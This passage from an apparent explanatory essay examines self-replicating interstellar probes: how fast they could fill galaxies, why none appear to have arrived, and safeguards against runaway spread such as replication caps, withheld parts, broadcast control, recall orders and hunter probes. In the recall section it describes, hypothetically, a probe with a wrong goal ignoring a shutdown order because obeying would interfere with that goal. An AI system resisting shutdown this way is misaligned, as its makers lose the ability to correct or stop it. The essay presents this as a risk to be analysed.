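| One infection per this many galaxies, spreading at 0.1c | The same, spreading near light speed | Fraction of the universe filled today |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 billion | 7% |
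| 1 million | 1 billion | 50% |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 99.9% |

In the middle row, at 0.1c, half of all galaxies are infected, although only one in a million started an infection. An infection that spreads ten times as fast covers 1,000 times the volume, so infections can be 1,000 times rarer and still fill as much of the universe.

A tenfold increase in the spawn rate, λ, takes the universe from half full to almost completely full. When f, the fraction of galaxies infected, is one half, each galaxy has a 1 in 2 chance of having escaped. Multiplying λ by ten raises that chance to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024, so 99.9 per cent of galaxies are infected. The start time matters less. If infections could not begin until 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, one infection per 240,000 galaxies, spreading at 0.1c, would fill half the universe.

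Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) compares this tipping point to water turning into steam. The comparison fits how the outcome changes with the spawn rate, but not how the universe fills over time. In Kipping's simplified version without cosmic expansion, kλ grows with the fourth power of the time since infections became possible. The universe therefore takes about 1.8 times as long to become 99.9 per cent full as to become half full, a difference of billions of years.

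The biggest uncertainty is whether any machine could make the journey between galaxies. Using Kipping's estimate of the density of galaxies, neighbours are typically about 15 million light years apart, or 150 million years of travel at 0.1c. A probe that could survive 50 years between stars might be unable to cross that gap. If no probe can, the universal version of the argument fails, but the original version, about our own galaxy, is unaffected.

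Armstrong and Sandberg argued in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that a civilisation spread across many stars could use modest amounts of energy and resources to launch missions to every galaxy it could ever reach, and that humanity could probably do it too. This supports the assumption that travel between galaxies wouldn't need too much energy or material, but it doesn't show how often anyone attempts it.

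Jay Olson had already used almost the same mathematics as Kipping in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014, journal version 2015). Olson's model can also include delays, competition between civilisations and resource use large enough to affect the expansion of the universe. Kipping left these out so that critics could not dismiss the whole calculation over one doubtful assumption.

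He had in mind the 2021 "grabby aliens" model by Robin Hanson and colleagues, in which expansionist civilisations visibly change the regions they occupy. The model relies on the idea that intelligent life must pass through several extremely unlikely evolutionary "hard steps". In 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged this idea, arguing that those steps might have happened when they did because Earth's environment had only just made them possible. Kipping's model doesn't need hard steps, but its constant spawn rate is also a guess.

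### Why might no probes have come?

The simplest explanation for the absence of alien probes is that civilisations are rare. Nobody knows how often life begins or how often it leads to technology, so we could easily be the only civilisation in the galaxy. Explaining why no probes have arrived from other galaxies requires civilisations to be much rarer. If probes can cross between galaxies at close to light speed, more than one runaway launch per 10²⁰ stars would have filled over half the universe by now.

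The restraint that Sagan and Newman expected would also explain the absence of probes, but a single civilisation that did not hold back could fill the galaxy with them. If 10,000 civilisations each had a 99.9 per cent chance of refraining, the chance that all would refrain is about 1 in 22,000. With only 100 civilisations, it is about 90 per cent. Restraint can therefore explain the absence only if civilisations are fairly rare or have some common reason to refrain. After Armstrong and Sandberg's paper appeared, a statement quoted by SciTechDaily made the same point about the wider universe, where restraint would have to hold without exception across billions of galaxies and billions of years.

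This objection defeats many explanations based on shared behaviour. Jason Wright and colleagues call the mistake the "monocultural fallacy", a term Kipping cites. It applies to the suggestion that aliens deliberately leave us alone, because every civilisation able to reach us would have to follow the same policy. The objection is weaker against physical limits, because they would affect every civilisation, as would be the case if no machine could survive between stars.

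*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable, so any surviving civilisations grow slowly. That could rule out some rapid expansions, but even a civilisation that grew very slowly could cross the galaxy in the time available.

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that civilisations would have good reasons to expand once AI systems could run industry away from their home planet. Small probes could study other worlds and carry backups of a civilisation's knowledge and biology. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 0.01c would need only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. At one launch a year, launching a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years would take about 10,000 years.

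Ivliev expects that any old, stable civilisation that expanded this way would do so quietly, using small machines that rarely communicate and make only a limited number of copies. But he doesn't think the solar system is full of hidden probes. His main explanation for why we haven't seen any is that no such civilisation near enough to reach us ever got to that stage.

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggested that rational AI advisers would discourage expansion driven by prestige. Partly in reply, Ivliev argues that launching backups is rational whenever pV > c, where p is the chance of a catastrophe at home, V is the value of what the civilisation would lose, and c is the cost of the probes. This leaves out the danger from the probes themselves. If they had a chance r of causing an equally bad disaster, the condition would be closer to (p − r)V > c. A civilisation that thought its probes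 were more dangerous than staying at home would have no reason to launch them, whatever they cost.

His estimate also depends on a 10-kilogram machine being able to make copies from local material, while Borgue and Hein's 70-kilogram probe still needed parts from Earth. Quiet expansion weakens his case for rarity, because the harder the probes are to detect, the less we learn from not finding them.

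David Brin's *The Great Silence* (1983) considers a more disturbing possibility, that self-reproducing machines destroy new civilisations soon after they start using radio. Exceptions are a problem for other explanations of the silence but help this one, because only one civilisation has to launch the machines, deliberately or by mistake. The galaxy would still be quiet if all the others were peaceful.

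We have been transmitting for about a century without being attacked, which counts against destroyers already stationed in the solar system but tells us little about more distant ones. If destroyers travelled at 0.1c and left as soon as they detected our signals, only those within about 9 light years could have arrived by now, and that region contains fewer than ten star systems. The destroyer hypothesis also requires machines that keep working, and keep the same goal, for perhaps billions of years. It is consistent with the lack of alien signals, but there is no direct evidence for it.

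### What the silence says about our own probes

Different explanations of the silence have very different implications for any probes we launch:

| Why we see no alien probes | What it would mean for ours |
|---|---|
| Nobody can build a probe that works | Ours would fail too |
| No other civilisation arose near enough | Nobody has tested the danger |
| Others arose but launched nothing | They may have had a good reason |
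| Others launched probes that stayed quiet and under control | Control is possible |
| Runaway probes overran other places but have not reached us | Ours could run away too |

The fact that runaway probes have not destroyed us does not show that the risk is small, because of observer selection. Observers can find themselves only where the conditions for their existence were met. If probes had consumed the Earth a billion years ago, nobody would be here to notice. We would therefore find our planet intact whether runaway probes were impossible or had already overrun most of the galaxy.

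Some evidence avoids this problem. People could exist in a solar system where probes had dismantled the asteroids but left the Earth alone, so the lack of any sign of this counts against that kind of probe. Distant galaxies can also provide evidence, because light from an infection that began a billion light years away would reach us about 9 billion years before probes travelling at 10 per cent of the speed of light. Ivliev notes that an infrared survey found no obvious galaxies in which a civilisation had turned most of the starlight into waste heat. That makes slow, conspicuous infections less likely. But probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only about 10 million years after the first light, and some infections might not change a galaxy's appearance.

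How much we can infer from our own existence depends on a disputed question about probability. In one possible universe of 1,000 galaxies, probes always break down near where they were launched, and every galaxy has observers. In another universe of the same size, runaway probes have overrun 999 galaxies, and only one still has observers. No observer in either universe has probes at home.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. All of them find no probes, so our finding none favours neither universe. Kipping makes a similar point about an infinite universe, where some regions would remain uninfected however common infections were. On this view, we can learn almost nothing about the risk from our existence alone.

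The Self-Indication Assumption gives more weight to possible universes with more observers. It would favour the safe universe in this example by 1,000 to 1. But Kipping assumes that the conditions that produce more civilisations also produce more infections. The number of observers in his model is then proportional to

λ × exp(−kλ)

The first part rises because more civilisations arise, and the second falls because infections leave them fewer places to arise. The product is greatest when kλ = 1, where about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the universe is already filled. At 0.1c, that corresponds to about one infection per 700,000 galaxies. A half-filled universe gets 94 per cent as much weight as the peak, while one that is 99.9 per cent filled gets only about 2 per cent.

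This reading is not very reassuring, because it means we probably live in one of the gaps that infections have not reached. Kipping thinks it also gives some support to the existence of infections, because the Self-Indication Assumption would lead us to expect a crowded universe if nothing removed observers. He acknowledges that there are other possible explanations. He also considers counting moments of observers' lives instead of observers, which seems to favour universes that fill even faster, but he warns that his model is too simple for a full calculation.

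The 63 per cent peak depends on assuming that civilisations and infections increase together. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) separates the rate at which civilisations like ours appear, γ, from the fraction of them that go on to expand across the universe, q. In Kipping's model, that would make λ equal to γq, and the number of observers proportional to γ × exp(−kγq). The peak stays at 63 per cent if q is fixed and γ varies, but if γ is fixed and q varies, the number of observers is highest when q is zero and nobody expands. The same assumption can therefore favour a universe with many civilisations that almost never launch an infection.

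A low q would make our probes unlikely to overrun other galaxies, but they could still be dangerous to us. Civilisations might fail to expand because they are careful, because their probes break down, or because they die first, in some cases perhaps because of their probes. A runaway lineage could destroy its makers' home and a few hundred nearby systems before it failed, and we probably wouldn't see it from here.

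## Could uncontrolled spread be prevented or stopped?

Probes could spread out of control because of a mutation, a wrong goal, a missing limit on copying or a deliberate release, and few safeguards work against all four. Makers can build limits into the probes before launch, but afterwards they can only send messages or more machines.

### Limiting the number of copies

Human cells can divide only about 50 times because each division shortens the telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of the chromosomes. Ellery proposes a mechanical version of this in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*.

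Ellery's machine stores its description in magnetic core memory, a grid of tiny magnetic rings that each hold one bit. A tail of blank rings leads into the description. Before the machine reproduces, it physically removes one ring from its own tail, then gives its copies tails of the same reduced length. When the tail runs out, reproduction stops. He considers this more robust than lowering a stored number, because radiation can change the number but can't replace a missing ring.

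If every machine makes two copies per cycle, the population triples each time. Thirteen cycles produce about 1.6 million machines, which Ellery thinks is enough to industrialise the Moon. For the galaxy, he expects 24 cycles to produce 424 billion machines. The formula in his article gives 282 billion. His figure is higher because it counts surviving machines again in every cycle. Either number exceeds the 100 billion probes needed to fill the galaxy.

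But with 5-light-year hops, 24 cycles would take the probes no more than 120 light years from home, and there are only about 16,000 stars within that distance. To cross the galaxy in 24 hops, they would have to travel more than 4,000 light years at a time. Makers could raise the cap to the 20,000 generations that short hops require, but the cap would then put no useful limit on the number of probes. Even 24 cycles could ruin a single star system. If all 282 billion probes stayed there and each needed as much ore as Freitas's design, they would have to dig up nearly three times the mass of the Earth.

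The cap also depends on a device that counts two copies for each ring the machine removes. If that device sticks, the machine keeps making copies. Ellery compares this to cancer, since 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours switch on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. The comparison is inexact because a stuck counter makes too many copies without lengthening the tail. As a last defence, he would store a computer virus that activates if the machine starts a third copy. The virus would rewrite the settings of the machine's neural networks so that new machines couldn't do anything useful.

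A working cap puts a limit on a design that otherwise has none, and it restricts how far a wrong goal or a mutation can spread. But a probe that can make memory rings can also make a longer tail and so get around the cap. A capable probe might do this if its goal favoured more copies. Anyone who wanted uncontrolled spread could also leave the cap out.

Core memory is also bulky. At the 1960s density that Ellery assumes, Freitas's 9-trillion-bit description would fill 9 million cubic metres, more than three times the volume of the Great Pyramid, so Ellery's machines would have to be much simpler than Freitas's.

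Barlow suggests reducing the number of replicators instead. In *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes*, once the fleet has explored a million or so systems, each factory that continues the expansion launches only about ten self-reproducing probes and sends scouts that can't reproduce to the other stars nearby. The fleet would still reach every star, but with about 1,000 times fewer full replications. Mutations would be rarer, but this wouldn't help if the original design were faulty.

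### Withholding parts or instructions

Makers could also withhold something the probes need. In *To evolve or not to evolve*, Ellery and Eiben design two such controls for machines on the Moon. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so Earth would supply the salt that the machines need to make magnets for their motors and to keep extracting metals. A depot at the lunar south pole would likewise control supplies of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium. These supply points would become bottlenecks as the population grew, and the salt control wouldn't work on Mars, which has its own salt.

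Interstellar probes could find sodium and chlorine in most planetary systems, so to limit their spread, their makers would have to withhold a manufactured part, such as a chip, and send the first probe with a fixed supply. If each part weighed one gram, a supply for 100 billion probes would weigh 100,000 tonnes. But a supply for 10,000 probes would weigh only 10 kilograms and would be enough to survey most of the stars within 100 light years.

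For a small survey, this is a better limit than Ellery's tail. A copying error might disable a counter but is very unlikely to give a probe a chip plant. The supply would also limit a probe with a wrong goal, unless the probe learned to make the part or took it from other probes. This limit wouldn't prevent someone who could make the part from releasing probes deliberately.

Another option, which Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, is to keep the description at home and transmit it. A central computer sends instructions to many simple constructors, which can't do anything on their own. Similarly, a cell's nucleus sends out RNA messages for up to ten million ribosomes to follow. Freitas and Merkle consider this design "inherently safe", especially when the central computer is large and under direct human control.

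Relying on broadcasts from home is much less practical between stars. At 10,000 bits per second, Freitas's description would take about 29 years to send, which is short compared with the replication time he gives. But if a probe 1,000 light years away asked how to mine an unfamiliar asteroid, it would wait 2,000 years for the answer. A probe that could work this out for itself would need a lot of memory, which it could use to record the broadcast and stop depending on home.

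Broadcasting the description protects against more routes to runaway spread than the other safeguards do, provided the probes can't record it. Errors in the description don't build up, because every generation receives a fresh copy. The makers can also correct a bad goal or stop transmitting. But they have to keep transmitting for as long as the expansion lasts, about 10 million years in Barlow's plan. Broadcasting also exposes the fleet to forged messages and, as Barlow warns, to computer viruses.

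Freitas and Merkle helped write the Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code for nanotechnology that recommends withheld parts, broadcast control, expiry dates, and encryption that would scramble a replicator's whole description after any copying error. Self-reproducing probes by definition break the code's first development principle, which is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

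### Calling the probes back

A radio signal can overtake any probe. Suppose the makers send a stop order 1,000 years after launch, when probes travelling at 0.1c without stopping are 100 light years away. The signal gains on them at 0.9c and reaches them in about 111 years. If the probes stop for 500 years at each star, their front is only 9 light years away and the order arrives in about 9 years. Only probes travelling close to the speed of light would be hard to reach. At 0.99c, the order would take 99,000 years to catch them.

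The makers also have to find out about a runaway before they can stop it. If it starts 9,000 light years away, the news takes 9,000 years to reach them, and a lineage spreading at 0.05c would advance about 950 light years before their stop order caught up. Neighbouring probes could react within decades, so it would help to let them issue the order themselves.

A recall therefore fails only if the probes don't obey it. If radiation breaks a probe's receiver, its copies will still have working receivers, so repeating the order would stop them. But if the fault is in the description used to build the copies, none of the probe's descendants will receive the order, and the recall will remove their competitors. If one in a million of 100 billion probes had inherited such a fault, 100,000 probes would go on copying themselves after the others had stopped.

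A probe with the wrong goal might receive an order to shut down and ignore it because obeying would interfere with that goal. For example, a probe that had to keep a map up to date would do less mapping if it shut down.

Barlow's plan also allows for the makers dying out or losing interest. Every 100 years, the colonies nearest Earth send it the question "Shall we continue?" If they receive no positive reply for 1,000 years, they order the rest of the fleet to stop building probes. The order passes from colony to colony through as many as 1,000 relays. If each relay worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the order would reach the end of only 37 per cent of chains that long. Makers could reverse the rule, so that each colony stops unless it keeps receiving permission. A broken relay would then halt the colonies beyond it, which is safer but could end the exploration early.

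### Sending hunters

If runaway probes ignored a recall, their makers could send other machines to destroy them. The time these hunters took to catch the leading runaways would depend on which machines had to stop along the way. The table assumes that the runaways travel at 0.1c with a 1,000-year head start, and that any stops last 500 years and occur every 5 light years.

| Hunters' speed | Who stops | Time to reach the front | Distance from home |
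|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11c | Nobody | 10,000 years | 1,100 light years |
| 0.2c | Nobody | 1,000 years | 200 light years |
| 0.11c | Both | 120,000 years | 1,100 light years |
| 0.11c | Only the runaways | 90 years | 10 light years |

Hunters travelling at 0.11c catch the front after 1,100 light years, whether both sides stop along the way or neither does. Stopping makes each 5-light-year hop take longer, but the hunters still save about 4.5 years per hop, so they need 220 hops to make up 1,000 years.

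Hunters would have to reach the front and also clear every system behind it. The makers could build one hunter for each of the roughly ten systems within 10 light years, but there are about 8 million stars within 1,100 light years. Hunters would almost certainly have to copy themselves to deal with that many, which would make them replicators too.

The hunters would then need all the safeguards that had failed in the original probes. If the same engineers built both, the hunters might even share the original flaw. A hunter's failure could also be worse. An exploring probe that loses its limit on copying makes too many explorers, while a hunter that misidentifies its targets could attack healthy probes or its makers' colonies. The computer scientist Bill Joy made a similar objection in 2000 to a proposed shield of nanomachines that would protect life on Earth from dangerous replicators. He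 feared that the shield might attack the living world, as an immune system can attack the body.

A limit on the number of generations would suit hunter probes better than explorers, because the makers could set it for the distance the hunters had to cover. Even so, hunters are worth sending only if runaway probes are known to exist and are more dangerous than the hunters themselves.

### The "grey goo" debate

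People have already debated whether replicators could spread out of control on Earth. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This danger became known as the "grey goo" problem.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast such machines could consume all life on Earth. If each took 100 seconds to copy itself and nothing else slowed them down, one machine's descendants could do it in about two hours. But machines drifting on the wind from a single place would take about a month to spread around the world. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that time to 40 minutes.

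Heat is harder to avoid, because taking molecules apart and rebuilding them gives off a lot of it. Machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. Faster machines would produce more heat and be easier to detect. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect every case he examined early enough for people to respond, and that such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident.

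Some of this applies to probes, since their spread also has a top speed and their factories also give off heat. But Freitas's reassurance depends on somebody being nearby to detect the machines and stop them, and at a distant star there may be only other probes.

The danger a replicator poses to living things also depends on what it is made of. By his figures, carbon makes up about 23 per cent of living matter but only 0.03 per cent of the Earth's crust, while aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the crust and is almost absent from living things. Consuming living things would therefore give nanomachines made mostly of carbon a concentrated source of material, whereas machines made of aluminium oxide would be much less of a direct threat to life.

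A factory can multiply its equipment without being able to survive in the wild. Freitas and Merkle describe robotic arms that build more arms, doubling in number until they cover two facing surfaces. The arms can't spread further because they depend on outside parts, power and control signals. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* therefore argues that self-replication is a poor test of whether a machine could spread out of control. Drexler and Chris Phoenix also argued that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines. Soon afterwards, in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had distracted people from more serious issues.

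That is a good reason not to build free-living replicators on Earth, and probably in much of the solar system. It doesn't apply to interstellar probes, which need complete closure.

### What the law requires

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main international agreement on space, doesn't mention self-reproducing machines, but several of its rules could apply to them. Article VI, quoted in Wikipedia's *Outer Space Treaty*, makes governments responsible for their citizens' and companies' activities in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision", so a company couldn't legally launch a probe without its government's approval. A government could hardly supervise a probe if orders took 1,000 years to reach it, so a strict reading of the article might rule out autonomous probes altogether.

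Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of space. According to GlobaLex, a legal research guide, this rule grew out of concern about biological contamination. COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, recommended sterilising spacecraft in 1964, while countries were drafting the treaty, and both the American and Soviet drafts included rules on contamination. COSPAR's current planetary protection policy, which is not legally binding, still mainly covers microbes and organic material. A sterile self-reproducing probe could meet the policy's limits on microbes even if it dismantled asteroids.

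The treaty doesn't define "harmful contamination", so a government could argue that runaway machines count, though the treaty's history makes that argument harder. Article IX also lets a country ask for consultations if it thinks another country's plans could interfere with peaceful activities in space, but the country asking can't veto the plans.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming celestial bodies by occupying them, so it would apply to a government that used probes to take control of other star systems. Responsibility for the probes' descendants is less clear, because the treaty's liability rule covers objects that a country launches into space, and a factory at another star would have built and launched the descendants.

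In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of safety issues, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature. Freitas and Merkle report that the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

### One builder is enough

Even a clear ban would have to last a very long time. If the chance of somebody breaking it were one in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one launch in 2,000 years would be 86 per cent. The people who most underestimated the danger would be the most likely to launch, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

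Freitas and Merkle argue that attempts to block nanotechnology research would fail and mostly slow down the responsible groups working on defences. This is a reasonable argument against banning research, but it doesn't justify a launch, because people can study defences without sending anything to another star. If the probes were large, a launch would also be easier to police than research, because other countries would almost certainly notice a 10-million-tonne starship like Freitas's leaving Jupiter's orbit. A 10-kilogram probe would be much easier to hide.

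There are reasons to build replicators besides the economic growth that Ellery predicts. Barlow expects his probes to take 4,500 years to return detailed data on every star system within about 30 light years. Ellery told Universe Today, in *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, that probes should scout other systems before people go. He added that a civilisation that found a probe wouldn't know where it had come from, whereas a radio signal would reveal its source. But a probe that depended on broadcasts from home could lose that advantage.

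The strongest case for building self-reproducing machines is industrial, and it doesn't require interstellar probes. Self-reproducing factories on the Moon could depend on salt from Earth, and engineers could reach them within days. The factories would still make runaway probes more likely in one way, by giving many more people the technology to build them.

Some people might want to launch probes to stop others from reaching other systems first. If a rival's fleet had a 10 per cent chance of spreading out of control, and a safer fleet with a 1 per cent chance could keep it out, launching the safer one would reduce the risk. But if 50 groups each launched a safer fleet for this reason, the chance of at least one spreading out of control would be about 40 per cent. The plan also works only if the safer fleet occupies systems instead of just visiting them.
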